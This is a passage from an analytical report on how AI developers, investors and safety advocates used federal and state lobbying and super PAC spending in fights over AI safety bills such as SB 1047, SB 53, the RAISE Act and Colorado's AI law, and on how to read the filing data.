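Federal lobbying by the leading AI developers has grown quickly since those first registrations. These totals for four companies are in millions of dollars and cover lobbying on all subjects, not only AI.

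| Company | 2025 | January–March 2026 | April–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 26.29 | 7.1 | 5.99 |
| Nvidia | 4.9 | – | 1.25 |
| Anthropic | 3.1 | 1.6 | 1.97 |
| OpenAI | – | 1.0 | 1.2 |

The 2025 totals for Meta and Nvidia come from *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, and the figures for early 2026 come from Axios. The second-quarter figures come from Stan (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*. Anthropic outspent Nvidia by itself, but OpenAI spent $50,000 less than Nvidia, despite what the title suggests.

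Anthropic spent more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. In the second quarter, Anthropic and OpenAI spent $3.17 million together, and Anthropic accounted for 62% of it. A researcher who counted both companies as opponents would report more than two and a half times as much opposition spending for that quarter as one who counted only OpenAI. Even OpenAI's total includes spending on subjects unrelated to safety.

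Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) lists the subjects the companies reported lobbying on that quarter. Anthropic's subjects included export controls, cybersecurity, AI safety standards, Defense Department procurement, AI in health care, and funding for the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department program. OpenAI lobbied on copyright, cloud computing and infrastructure, cybersecurity and privacy. Meta lobbied on children's online safety, privacy, AI transparency and energy infrastructure, among other issues. Only a few of these subjects clearly involve safety rules, and none comes with a dollar figure.

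In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic, which led to its models going offline and to negotiations with the government. Lobbying over the controls could explain part of the 26% increase in its spending from the first quarter to the second. But Anthropic had already increased its lobbying in every quarter but one since the end of 2023, according to the Washington Examiner, so the controls can't explain the longer trend.

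Nvidia's lobbying budget grew sevenfold from 2024 to 2025. The company's most obvious interest in Washington in 2025 was whether it could sell advanced chips to China. The government reversed its ban on such sales, and *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* treats the reversal as one of the rewards for the industry's spending. The increase may therefore not have been a reaction to state AI laws such as SB 53, which bind the developers of large models.

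POGO's total of about $7.5 million for lobbying by OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia in July through September 2026 is probably too high. It was 23% higher than POGO's figure for the second quarter, which implies about $6.1 million for that quarter, but the three companies' own second-quarter reports add up to only $4.42 million. POGO may have added the fees that outside firms reported, which the companies' totals already include.

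24 Orë's *Nvidia, Anthropic dhe OpenAI shënojnë tremujorin rekord të lobimit në Uashington* (2026), an Albanian news report, gives a lower figure of nearly $6 million for the three companies' third-quarter spending, a record for each of them. That would be an increase of about a third on the second quarter. Spending rose by either method, but the two dollar totals should not be used in the same series.

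The spending total POGO reported includes Anthropic's, and POGO notes that some companies favor more oversight. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the safety group Alliance for Secure AI Action, therefore overstated the case when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability". He more plausibly attributes the growth in spending to public demand for regulation, which would make it a response to the threat of new rules. Members of Congress had introduced at least 99 bills on AI by then. About half of them aimed to reduce harms from the technology, according to the American Action Forum, a policy institute.

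If the threat of regulation were the main cause, though, the older technology companies should probably have increased their lobbying too. Meta spent $5.9 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026 (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*) and $5.8 million in the same quarter of 2025 (Axios, 2025, *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up*). Stan reports that the seven largest technology companies together spent almost exactly as much in the second quarter of 2026 as in the first. They may have shifted existing lobbyists to AI without spending more, or put their money into elections instead. But the newcomers may also have simply been building the Washington offices that their larger rivals already had, which would explain why spending grew rapidly at two young AI developers and stayed flat at the established companies.

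Even a clear opponent of AI safety rules can spend most of its lobbying budget on other issues. According to congress.wiki, Andreessen Horowitz reported $320,000 of lobbying through one outside firm, Cornerstone Government Affairs, mainly on cryptocurrency, securities and energy. Adding that money to Andreessen Horowitz's spending against AI rules would count lobbying on digital assets as opposition to AI safety policy.

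## State lobbying reports on AI bills

State lobbying reports often name the bill and give the client's position on it. Federal forms have no field for the position, and many entries don't name a bill. State reports also cover the most important fights, since SB 1047, SB 53 and the RAISE Act were all state bills. The most detailed reports come from Colorado, where about 90 organizations reported lobbying on an AI bill in 2024, most of them within two weeks of its introduction. After it became law, about as many lobbied on a bill to revise it. Enactment did not bring in many more organizations, but it seems to have made them respond faster.

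Colorado's law is the best case for comparing reactions to a proposal with reactions to an enacted law, because it passed more than a year before the California and New York laws and legislators reopened it three times in the next two years. It deals with discrimination by automated systems, so it is not one of the safety advocates' gains.

### What lobbyists have to report

| | California | New York | Colorado |
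|---|---|---|---|
| Bill number | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Position | No | Not in the 2025 reports | Supporting, opposing, amending or monitoring |
| Reporting period | Quarter | Two months | Month, plus a notice within 72 hours during a session |
| Money | Totals that cover all bills | Totals that cover all bills | Totals that cover all bills |

Colorado's lobbying records are unusually precise because of its reporting deadline. During a legislative session, a professional lobbyist has 72 hours to report taking up a new bill or changing position on an old one, according to the Colorado Secretary of State's *Lobbyist FAQs*. The 2019 act behind the rule requires the bill number and one of the four positions, according to the Colorado General Assembly's summary, *HB19-1248*.

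"Amending" is the hardest position to interpret, because an organization that reports it may want a stronger bill, want a weaker one, or prefer to kill the bill but expect it to pass. "Monitoring" is clearer. A draft rule from the Colorado Secretary of State (2018) defined it as neither voicing support or opposition nor trying to influence officials on the bill. Under the statute, reproduced in the Colorado Secretary of State's *C.R.S. Title 24 Government*, a reported position is accurate only for the day of the report and does not bind the client.

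Some of the start dates also appear to be wrong. One of Amazon's lobbyists reported monitoring Colorado's 2024 AI bill from March 1, almost six weeks before its introduction, and several other entries begin on April 1. Because these dates all fall on the first of a month, the lobbyists probably entered the first day of the reporting month instead of the day they started, though they may have known the bill was coming.

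Reported payments are even less reliable. The Colorado Sun (2020) found that the state's reports often count the same money twice, first when a client pays a lobbying firm and again when the firm pays its employees or subcontractors.

### California: SB 1047 and SB 53

OpenAI hired its first lobbyist in Sacramento in the spring of 2024, according to KQED's *How California Lawmakers' AI Bills Could Set a New Code of Conduct*. It had registered its first in-house lobbyist in Washington about six months earlier. The Sacramento hire could have been a response to SB 1047, which Wiener had introduced in February 2024, or to Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's bill on AI discrimination, which OpenAI also lobbied against that year.

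Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI lobbied against both bills, but nearly 100 companies from many industries opposed Bauer-Kahan's bill, including the insurer Blue Shield of California, the dating company Bumble and the drug maker Pfizer. KQED notes that SB 1047 did not attract opposition of that kind. This fits the threats explanation, which predicts that the firms a bill would regulate will lobby hardest. SB 1047 would have applied only to developers of the most expensive models, while a discrimination bill can affect any company that uses software to make decisions about people.

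SB 1047 would not have bound venture capital firms directly, but Pluribus News reports that it "activated" their industry, including Andreessen Horowitz. Anjney Midha, a partner at the firm, warned in June 2024 that the bill would "set a precedent for other states". The Senate had passed it in May, but the Assembly had not yet voted, so Midha was reacting to a bill that might become law, and partly to the prospect of later bills in other states.

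Legislative analyses can show the positions that California's lobbying reports leave out, because committee staff list the organizations that have written to support or oppose a bill. Meta, Microsoft and Google all sent lawmakers long letters on SB 1047, according to Local News Matters' *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI regulation* (2024). The lists will not match the lobbying reports exactly, because a startup can sign a letter without hiring a lobbyist and a large company can lobby without signing anything.

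California's quarterly reports are too coarse to show which stage of SB 1047 a company was responding to. The last committee votes, final passage and the veto all came between July and September 2024, so a report for that quarter combines lobbying of legislators with lobbying of Newsom. The October-to-December reports for 2024 and 2025 are more useful because they cover almost only the aftermath of his decisions. He vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024, and signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025.

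Searching for a single bill number can also miss lobbying on the same policy. The encyclopedia entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* notes that the outline of SB 1047 Wiener published in September 2023 had its own number, SB 294, so a search for "SB 1047" would miss any company that began lobbying then. After the veto, Newsom set up a working group whose March 2025 report became the basis for SB 53, according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*. A company could have tried to influence the group that winter without listing a bill.

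SB 53 also changed a great deal under the same number. Wiener introduced it in January 2025 but did not add its main transparency duties for developers until July. A company that listed SB 53 in its first report of the year was lobbying on a much narrower bill than the one Newsom signed. OpenAI clarified its position in a letter to Newsom that August, asking California to accept participation in a European code of practice, or cooperation with the federal government's AI testing center, as compliance with state rules.

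The state reports do not divide spending by bill, so the totals are weak evidence of how much companies spent on any one bill. Google spent more than $3 million on lobbying in Sacramento in 2025 and Meta spent nearly $5 million, with large increases in the second half of the year, according to the Daily Journal's *Tech lobbying surge may signal momentum for AI rules*. Both SB 53 and AB 1064, Bauer-Kahan's bill on children's use of chatbots, were nearing passage then, and both companies listed AB 1064 in their reports. Bauer-Kahan said social media companies had spent more than $1 million on new lobbyists to fight her in the last week of the session, but the reports cannot confirm that figure.

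### New York: the RAISE Act

New York's two-month reporting periods separate the stages of the RAISE Act better than California's quarterly periods would. Legislators introduced the bill in March 2025, and the Senate passed it on June 12, after the Assembly had done so, according to *As New York legislature adjourns, the RAISE Act awaits Gov. Hochul's signature* (2025). Hochul signed it on December 19. Lobbying over passage should therefore appear mostly in the May–June reports, and lobbying over the final decision mostly in the November–December reports, with two full periods in between.

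Some of the growth in AI lobbying in New York began before the RAISE Act. Several large technology companies had increased their spending on AI lobbying in the state since 2023, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big for New York Influence in AI Regulation War* (2025). Alphabet, Google's parent company, and Meta had concentrated their spending on bills like the RAISE Act, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025). The act may explain what these companies lobbied on in 2025, but not the earlier rise in AI lobbying.

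Anthropic first registered to lobby in New York in July 2025, a few weeks after the legislature passed the RAISE Act. It probably wanted to influence what happened next, but its registration does not show that it wanted a veto. Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 two months later.

The American Innovators Network is a much better candidate for countermobilization. Tech Policy Press' *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills* describes it as a coalition of AI startups led by Andreessen Horowitz and the startup investor Y Combinator. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* reports, based on advertising records, that the network had spent almost $60,000 on Google ads against the act since late June 2025, after the legislature passed it and while Hochul was deciding whether to sign it. Some of the network's Facebook ads gave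 readers a form letter to send to her office.

That year the network also ran ads against AB 1064 in California, and in August it reported lobbying on Colorado's AI law. No state had yet enacted a safety law like SB 53, so at least in New York the network was responding to the prospect of a law. The network was new and campaigned on AI bills in several states, which makes it stronger evidence of organized opposition than a large company that adds one more bill to its quarterly report.

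Andrew Gounardes, the act's sponsor in the state Senate, told Transformer he had not seen such intense lobbying since social media companies fought an earlier measure. Legislators weakened the bill by dropping its original requirement that developers hire outside auditors and its protections for employees who reported risks, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The lobbying reports cannot show who secured those changes.

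Hochul signed the act after agreeing with the legislature to amend it further in January 2026, according to JD Supra's *New York Laws "RAISE" the Bar in Addressing AI Safety*. Lobbying on the act in early 2026 could therefore be the last stage of the fight over the bill rather than a new reaction to the law.

### Colorado before and after enactment

The bill-tracking service FastDemocracy copies Colorado's lobbying filings into a table for each bill. The counts below come from those tables, with different spellings of a client's name counted as one organization. They include only the earliest filings for the special session.

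| | 2024 bill (SB 24-205) | Spring 2025 rewrite (SB 25-318) | August 2025 special session (SB 25B-004), early filings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduced | April 10, 2024 | April 28, 2025 | August 21, 2025 |
| Outcome | Signed May 17, 2024 | Died in committee May 5, 2025 | Signed August 28, 2025, as a delay |
| Organizations | About 90 | About 95 | 24 |
| Ever reported opposing | 14 | 7 | 0 |
| Ever reported supporting | 1 | 1 | 4 |

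FastDemocracy's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) covers the original bill. About four-fifths of the organizations had a start date on or before April 24, the day of the first committee vote. Most were from outside the AI industry, including hospitals, insurers, banks, airlines and cable companies, all of which might use automated systems to make decisions about people. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft reported amending or monitoring the bill but never opposing it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Andreessen Horowitz do not appear.

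Fourteen organizations reported opposing the bill at some point. Nine were companies or business groups that did so before the governor signed it, including Verizon, the Denver Metro Chamber of Commerce and the Consumer Technology Association. A tenth, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, listed its opposition as starting a week after the signing. The other four were unions. Three of them opposed the bill from mid-April and changed their reported position to amending or monitoring in early May, when legislators were amending it. The unions probably had different reasons from the chambers of commerce, so counting every "opposing" entry would overstate business opposition.

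Some old positions also stay in the record. One lobbyist's three entries for the Colorado AFL-CIO, a federation of unions, list it as opposing, amending and monitoring the bill, all with an end date of June 30, presumably because he never closed the earlier entries. The entry with the latest start date is a better guide to the federation's final position.

The number of organizations reporting positions hardly changed after enactment. FastDemocracy's *Artificial Intelligence Consumer Protections* (2025) lists about 95 on the spring 2025 rewrite. More than half, including IBM, Mastercard and JPMorgan Chase, had not reported a position on the 2024 bill. Thirteen of these newcomers were clients of one lobbying firm, HB Strategies, which reported positions for 11 of them on a single day, including IBM, two rural counties and an association of movie theater owners. Those 11 reports probably reflect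 the firm's filing practices more than a reaction by organizations that had just discovered the law applied to them. About 50 organizations from 2024 dropped out, including Meta, Microsoft and Uber.

Organizations responded faster to the 2025 rewrite than to the 2024 bill. About 90 reported lobbying start dates in the first week after the rewrite was introduced, compared with about 50 for the 2024 bill. By 2025, many lobbyists already knew the issue and had a client with something at stake, so enactment may have made them more alert. The legislative session was also about to end, so they had no time to wait.

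Positions on the rewrite, SB 25-318, are hard to compare with positions on the original bill, because an organization could oppose the rewrite either to defend the existing law or because it wanted a bigger change. The seven organizations opposed included the Colorado Technology Association, which probably thought the rewrite left too much of the law in place, and an association of lawyers who represent employees, which probably thought it removed too much.

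Another Colorado bill, HB25-1212 from early 2025, was closer to safety advocates' concerns because it dealt with AI and public safety. Colorado Capitol Watch's *Lobbyist Filings for Bill* shows the Colorado Competitive Council, a business group, opposing it from February 18 and Comcast from February 27. Neither had reported opposing the 2024 bill. Their positions could have hardened after the 2024 bill became law, or they could have disliked the new bill more.

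### The special session and the 2026 replacement

Governor Jared Polis put the AI law on the agenda of a special session in August 2025. The early filings in FastDemocracy's *Increase Transparency for Algorithmic Systems* (2025) list the ACLU of Colorado and the AFL-CIO among the supporters of SB 25B-004, a replacement proposed by Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez. Colorado Politics (2025) also reported that unions and consumer advocates supported the bill.

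The same article quotes a chamber of commerce leader who complained that the state was regulating AI before understanding it. Yet no business group in the early filings reported opposing the bill. Fourteen organizations chose "amending", including Microsoft, the American Innovators Network and TechNet, a technology trade group. *AI companies' policy advocacy (Sep 2025)* (2025), a compilation of industry positions, reports that TechNet also supported federal preemption of state AI laws. Counting only the groups that chose "opposing" would miss most of the resistance to this bill.

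The bill's supporters did not get the measure they had supported. Axios' *Colorado's special session ends in acrimony over AI, harassment claim* (2025) reports that the final version only delayed the 2024 law from February to June 2026. Anyone who read the early filings alongside the final vote would wrongly conclude that the ACLU and the unions had won.

More than 100 organizations and about 150 lobbyists worked on AI in the special session, according to an Axios count cited in Business Law Today's *Colorado's AI Act*. The organizations included unions, civil rights groups and local governments, so Bzdek (2025) misread the count in *The big winner of the special session?* by writing that the technology industry had hired all 150 lobbyists and outnumbered the state's 100 legislators.

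The special-session total, compared with the roughly 90 organizations of 2024, is more evidence that enactment did not greatly increase the number of organizations involved. The total could have been higher: in 2026, more than 200 companies and organizations hired lobbyists to track a Colorado worker safety bill, and nine other bills attracted more than 100, according to Axios (2026). By that standard, the AI law drew about as much lobbying as the most heavily lobbied bills of an ordinary session. This weakens the gains explanation, at least for discrimination rules, because most of the organizations got involved when the bill was only a proposal.

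The effect on spending may have been larger. In *'Massive amounts of money' doomed Colorado's landmark 2024 AI law, sponsor says*, Woodruff (2026) reports that Rodriguez blamed "massive amounts of money" from technology companies when he gave up much of the 2024 law. There is no public total for how much of that money went to lobbying on AI. Axios' *Capitol Pulse* (2024) reports that Colorado's lobbyists earned a record $69.6 million from all clients in the year to mid-2024, more than twice as much as a decade earlier. Part of any increase since then would therefore probably have happened without the law.

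Lobbying reports on the 2026 replacement, SB 26-189, come too late to show when the effort to weaken the law began, because the important bargaining ended before legislators introduced the bill. Polis had convened a task force on the recommendation of the Colorado Chamber of Commerce, and in March the task force released a draft almost identical to the final bill. Legislators introduced the bill on May 1 and Polis signed it on May 14, according to FastDemocracy's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026).

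Public positions on the replacement bill are just as easy to misread. According to a Colorado General Assembly hearing record, the ACLU of Colorado testified in support of the bill even though it scaled back consumer protections. Axios' *Biz lobby claims major victories in legislative session* (2026) describes the same bill as a major win for business. Both sides could support it because they had already compromised in the task force.

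The clearest reaction to the enacted law came in court and does not appear in lobbying reports. Elon Musk's AI company xAI and the US Department of Justice challenged the law, and in April 2026 the state's attorney general agreed to suspend enforcement. Companies can sue only once a bill becomes law, so a researcher who looked only at lobbying would understate how much opposition enactment produced.

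### Comparing the three states

Adding up the three states' figures would count the same opponents several times. Google, for example, lobbied in all three. The spending totals also cover different periods and different mixes of bills, and only Colorado's reports include positions on bills.

The legislative calendar can also make separate lobbying efforts look like a campaign spreading from state to state. Colorado's regular session ends in May, New York's usually ends in June, and California's bills reach the governor in September. Lobbying on AI bills could peak in that order only because lobbyists in each state followed their own legislature's deadlines. A fair analysis would compare each AI bill with other heavily lobbied bills in the same session. For California and New York, it would also record the first report in which each company named the bill and match it to a dated letter or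 statement of opposition.

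## Super PAC filings and the order in which the two sides entered elections

In elections, opponents of AI safety rules organized first. Their main super PAC network, Leading the Future, registered in August 2025, and the safety advocates' main network, Public First, followed within about four months to counter it. This order is much clearer than anything in the lobbying reports because super PAC filings often give the exact day of a registration, gift or advertisement. Leading the Future may itself have been a response to safety advocates' gains, but its founders could also have been preparing for the 2026 elections and copying a method that seemed to have worked for the cryptocurrency industry.

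### What super PACs have to report

A super PAC must register with the Federal Election Commission (FEC) within 10 days of raising or spending more than $1,000 in a calendar year, according to the FEC's *Registering as a Super PAC*. It may register earlier. On the form, the committee lists its name, treasurer, bank and affiliated committees, but not its donors or aims.

The committee's regular reports must name everyone who has given more than $200, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 52 Voting and Elections*, a summary of the statute. Committees file these reports quarterly or monthly in election years. In odd-numbered years, those that do not report monthly file only at the end of July and the end of the following January.

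The public learns about advertisements much sooner. According to the FEC's *Independent expenditures*, a committee that spends $10,000 or more on a race must report it within 48 hours. In the last weeks before the election, the threshold falls to $1,000 and the deadline to 24 hours. Both deadlines are counted from when the advertisement reaches the public, not from when the committee pays for it.

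| Record | Date it gives | When the public can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Day the committee filed | Once the committee files |
| Contribution | Day the committee received the money | Up to seven months later in an odd-numbered year |
| Independent expenditure | Day the advertisement appeared | Usually within 48 hours |

Leading the Future registered two weeks after the July 2025 filing deadline, so its first list of donors came out the following January. Its *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) shows that Andreessen Horowitz's management company gave $25 million on August 22, 2025, and attributes half to each of the firm's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife, Anna, gave $12.5 million each on September 12. The committee filed the report on January 30, 2026, 161 days after the first of these gifts.

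Sorting events by the date they became public would reverse the order in which the two sides entered. Public First's lead committee registered in December 2025, seven weeks before the filing that disclosed the August gifts. Its founders could already have known about their opponents, though, because news reports had named their opponents' main backers at the August launch.

### Who entered first

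| Date | Side | Event |
|---|---|---|
| August 15, 2025 | Opposition | Leading the Future registers |
| August 20, 2025 | Opposition | American Mission, its Republican affiliate, registers |
| August 22, 2025 | Opposition | Andreessen and Horowitz give $12.5 million each |
| September 12, 2025 | Opposition | Greg and Anna Brockman give $12.5 million each |
| October 15, 2025 | Opposition | Think Big, its Democratic affiliate, registers |
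| December 12, 2025 | Safety | Public First's lead committee registers |
| February 11, 2026 | Opposition | Andreessen and Horowitz give another $12.5 million each |
| February 2026 | Safety | Anthropic gives $20 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit |
| July 21, 2026 | Safety | Anthropic announces another $20 million for Public First Action |

The opposition's registration dates come from *Complaint* (2026), which the watchdog group Campaign Legal Center filed with the FEC. The date for Public First comes from a campaign finance tracker run by Molly White's newsletter, Citation Needed.

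Public First probably entered slightly before December 12. Citation Needed's *Public First* lists committee numbers for its two party affiliates, Jobs and Democracy PAC for Democrats and Defending Our Values for Republicans. Their numbers are higher than Think Big's but lower than the lead committee's. The FEC assigns these numbers when committees register, apparently in rising order, so the affiliates probably registered between mid-October and December 12. Even mid-October is two months after Leading the Future registered.

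There is also good evidence that Public First was responding to Leading the Future. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Public First launched to counter Leading the Future's influence. It has the same structure, with a lead committee, an affiliate for each party and a nonprofit that doesn't have to name its donors. It also spent most of its money defending the one candidate Leading the Future tried to defeat.

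In elections, the AI industry's supporters organized first, and safety advocates reacted with Public First. This reverses the simple account of movement and countermovement, in which safety advocates win something and the industry then organizes against them. Public First is a clearer case of countermobilization than anything in the federal lobbying data.

The order in which the two sides entered elections does not make safety advocates the countermovement in the wider conflict, because the American Innovators Network had responded to them over the RAISE Act a few months earlier.

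### Meta's committees and Anthropic's gifts

Meta funded its own committees. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, a spending tracker, lists four: Forge the Future for state races in Texas, Making Our Tomorrow for those in Illinois, American Tech Excellence with $45 million, and META California with $20 million. The last two were still dormant around June 2026, and Meta's committees had spent only $1.9 million in total.

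These committees are weaker evidence of opposition to safety rules than Leading the Future is. Meta has also lobbied on state bills about children's use of chatbots, and a large fund for state elections could be meant to influence those bills. Much of the committees' activity is also missing from FEC records, because committees that spend on state races report to the states.

Anthropic gave $40 million in two donations to Public First Action, the 501(c)(4) nonprofit behind the Public First super PACs. Anthropic (2026) said both donations were for public education and policy work and "cannot be used to influence the election of any candidate". If Public First Action keeps to those terms, none of the $40 million should be counted as election spending.

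The gifts could still indirectly support election spending. If Anthropic's money pays for Public First Action's educational work, the group can use other donors' money for elections. Transformer's *What's happened to MAGA's $100m AI push?* explains that a 501(c)(4) may also work on elections as long as this is not the majority of what it does. A large gift for education could therefore increase the amount the group can lawfully spend on elections.

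Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million directly to Public First's super PAC on May 4, 2026, and Citation Needed lists another $2.15 million from five other Anthropic employees in June. Those gifts came as the New York primary approached, months after Public First entered elections, so they do not help establish when it started.

### Did Leading the Future react to safety advocates' gains?

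Leading the Future registered 45 days after the Senate voted to remove the moratorium on state AI laws and 64 days after New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act. The two state bills became law after the super PAC registered, so the Senate vote is the only recent gain that could have prompted the launch, although the prospect of the laws might have contributed.

The network's goals fit that explanation. It said it would support candidates committed to a "national regulatory framework for AI", which NOTUS (2026), a Washington news outlet, describes as an industry euphemism for blocking state AI laws. The moratorium would have blocked such laws, and after its 99–1 defeat, its supporters had good reason to want a different Congress. The Brennan Center (2025) reported that these supporters had already signaled that they planned to try again.

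But 45 days is not long to plan a national network and persuade donors to commit tens of millions of dollars. The encyclopedia entry *Leading the Future* says the launch followed talks between Collin McCune of Andreessen Horowitz and Chris Lehane of OpenAI. If they began talking before July 1, the Senate vote did not start the project, though it could have led donors to give more. Super PACs do not have to report such talks, so FEC records cannot show when they began.

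The second $25 million that Andreessen and Horowitz gave Leading the Future, in February 2026, was probably an installment on an earlier pledge rather than a reaction to the RAISE Act, which Hochul had signed less than two months before. News reports had described the group as a $100 million effort since August 2025, when it had received only $25.1 million. Tech Oversight (2026), a group critical of the industry, also said it was unclear whether the February money was new.

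#### The election calendar

Anyone who wanted to influence the 2026 midterms had reason to organize in 2025, whatever happened in the Senate. Congressional primaries would begin in March 2026, and donors were giving unusually early. The Brennan Center reported that the main pro-Trump super PAC had raised a record $200 million in eight months, during what is often a quiet period for campaign finance.

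The network's spending followed the election calendar. The FEC's *Independent Expenditure-Only Political Committees (Super PACs)* (2026) shows that Think Big spent $118,350 on independent expenditures in 2025. By December 1, 2026, its total was $18.79 million, according to Transformer's *Think Big* (2026), so more than 99% of its spending came in the election year. A jump in advertising in the spring of 2026 reflects the timing of state primaries, and researchers should not treat it as a response to whatever law or order came just before.

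Sledge calls Leading the Future the first big AI super PAC. The election calendar does not explain why there was no comparable effort in 2024, because that was an election year and SB 1047 was before California's legislature for much of it. The bill's opponents may have had too little time to organize. They may also not have thought of using a super PAC until they saw one work.

#### The Fairshake model

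Fairshake, a super PAC network funded by cryptocurrency companies, gave them an example. According to The Nation, it spent more than $133 million in the 2024 election cycle, supporting friendly candidates in both parties and attacking a few critics of the industry. When Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio lost his seat that November, Fairshake took credit almost immediately (White 2026, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*).

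Like Fairshake, Leading the Future supports friendly candidates in both parties and passes money from a lead committee to one affiliate for each party. Citation Needed's tracker page *Leading the Future* says the network is explicitly modeled on Fairshake and shares a strategist with it. The crypto network's apparent success became clear in November 2024, and the next regular federal elections were in 2026. Fairshake's example and the election calendar explain the method and much of the timing, even without the Senate vote.

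AI donors had also begun spending heavily on politics before the vote. Campaign Legal Center dates the start to late 2024, when they joined other industries in giving to Donald Trump's inauguration. This fits the explanation that opponents organized when allies came to power, although companies also had many reasons unrelated to safety rules to please a new president.

Fairshake and the election calendar together explain the launch of Leading the Future about as well as the Senate vote does, but they don't explain the network's policy goal. Donors are unlikely to have put $50 million into a super PAC in a month unless they expected AI rules they disliked, so it is reasonable to call Leading the Future a response to the threat of regulation. The dates are consistent with it being a response to the Senate vote specifically, but they don't establish that.

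### Announced totals, receipts and spending

Published totals for AI money in the 2026 elections range from tens of millions of dollars to more than $180 million, partly because they measure different things.

| | Leading the Future network | Public First network |
|---|---|---|
| Announced fundraising | More than $140 million by April 2026 | More than $80 million by mid-2026 |
| Super PAC receipts from outside the network | About $75.8 million | Incomplete |
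| Independent expenditures | $37.6 million after the election | $23.3 million by late October 2026 |

The announced totals include money raised by the affiliated nonprofits, whose income the public cannot check for a year or more. Axios reported Leading the Future's total, and its article *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* reported the other. Leading the Future's receipts come from Citation Needed's *Networks*, and the spending totals come from the same tracker's pages on each network. Super PACs' reports for October 15 to November 23 were due on December 3, according to the FEC's *General election report notice for quarterly filing PACs and parties (2026)*, so late contributions could still change the receipts.

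Leading the Future's announced total probably included pledges. The network said it had raised $125 million by the end of 2025 and had $70 million left, NOTUS reported. If it had received all $125 million, it would have spent about $55 million in less than five months. Its super PACs had paid out less than $1.5 million, not counting transfers between them. The rest of the $55 million must either have gone through its nonprofit, Build American AI, or not yet have arrived.

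An announcement may also lead to no election spending. Transformer looked for Innovation Council Action, a group aligned with Trump that was supposed to spend $100 million supporting AI, and found no record of it spending on federal elections or giving to federal PACs. A chart of announced money would therefore show a major opponent that is missing from a chart of FEC spending.

Even the filed amounts are easy to count twice. Leading the Future's reports list $50 million in payments from Andreessen and Horowitz's firm, then attribute the same money to the two partners. Campaign Legal Center listed $50 million from the firm plus $25 million from each partner. With the other donors, its list adds up to about $125 million, but Leading the Future had received only about $75 million.

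Transfers between affiliates cause the same problem. Think Big had received $25.03 million by October 14, 2026, of which $24.5 million came from Leading the Future, according to Transformer. The only money it received from outside the network was $500,000 from the investor Ron Conway. The tracker page *Leading the Future* puts the network's combined receipts at $80.8 million, apparently because it counts one $5 million transfer to Think Big as new money.

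Independent expenditures are the best measure of how much each side tried to influence voters. Leading the Future's network spent $37.6 million on them: $18.8 million through Think Big, $16.3 million through American Mission and $2.5 million through Building the Future. This is almost $10 million more than Gage reported for the technology investors' side just after the election, so Gage's total probably left out part of the network. Gage's total for the other side is still higher, but it includes AI populists as well as safety advocates. Public First alone had spent less than Leading the Future.

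Some of the $37.6 million also had little to do with safety rules. Building the Future supports candidates who favor data centers and began advertising only in mid-October. Transformer's *Building the Future* (2026) shows that the group spent all its money on Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina.

The receipts Citation Needed lists for Public First's super PACs are too low, at $12.9 million against $23.3 million in spending. Part of the difference is probably the nearly $10 million that Public First Action gave Jobs and Democracy PAC in the second quarter of 2026, which Axios found in the filings. Campaign Legal Center's larger estimate of more than $180 million combines gifts from AI donors on both sides, including Anthropic, so it measures the industry's political giving rather than the size of the opposition.

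Spending fell after the primaries. Sledge found that the two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries and that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending went to contested general election races. Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on general election races by October 26 and had reported $34 million in cash across its network, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of Sledge's analysis. Observers told Sledge that the super PACs had realized how unpopular AI had become. Given this explanation and the network's remaining cash, the lower spending is poor evidence that opposition to safety rules had weakened.

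### The race in New York's 12th district

The race for New York's 12th congressional district is the clearest example of a network choosing a target because of AI policy. Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act, was running in the Democratic primary to succeed Representative Jerry Nadler. Leading the Future's network spent $8.2 million against him. Bores was the only candidate it tried to defeat in the 50 races where it spent money, and its other $29.4 million supported candidates.

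The network did not need to attack anyone to gain allies in Congress. Its attack on a candidate who had written a state safety law showed legislators in other states what they might face if they wrote one too. The network may also have chosen this race because outside money can have more effect in a crowded primary with no incumbent.

But the spending came too late to stop the RAISE Act. Think Big spent $118,350 in 2025, almost certainly on this race, since NOTUS reported in January that the network had entered only two congressional races and was supporting a Republican in the other. Campaign Legal Center put the spending against Bores at just over $2.4 million in early May 2026, so about 70% of the $8.2 million came in the final weeks before the June primary, when the act had been law for several months.

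The attack on Bores is therefore good evidence of retaliation for a gain, but weaker evidence of why the founders created the network the previous August. They could have created it to win preemption, or because Fairshake had succeeded, and picked Bores later as the most suitable target.

On the safety side, Jobs and Democracy PAC spent $13.2 million supporting Bores, about 60% more than Think Big spent against him. That was 56% of the Public First network's total spending. By Sledge's count, the two networks together spent $21.3 million on this primary, about two-fifths of what they spent on primaries nationwide.

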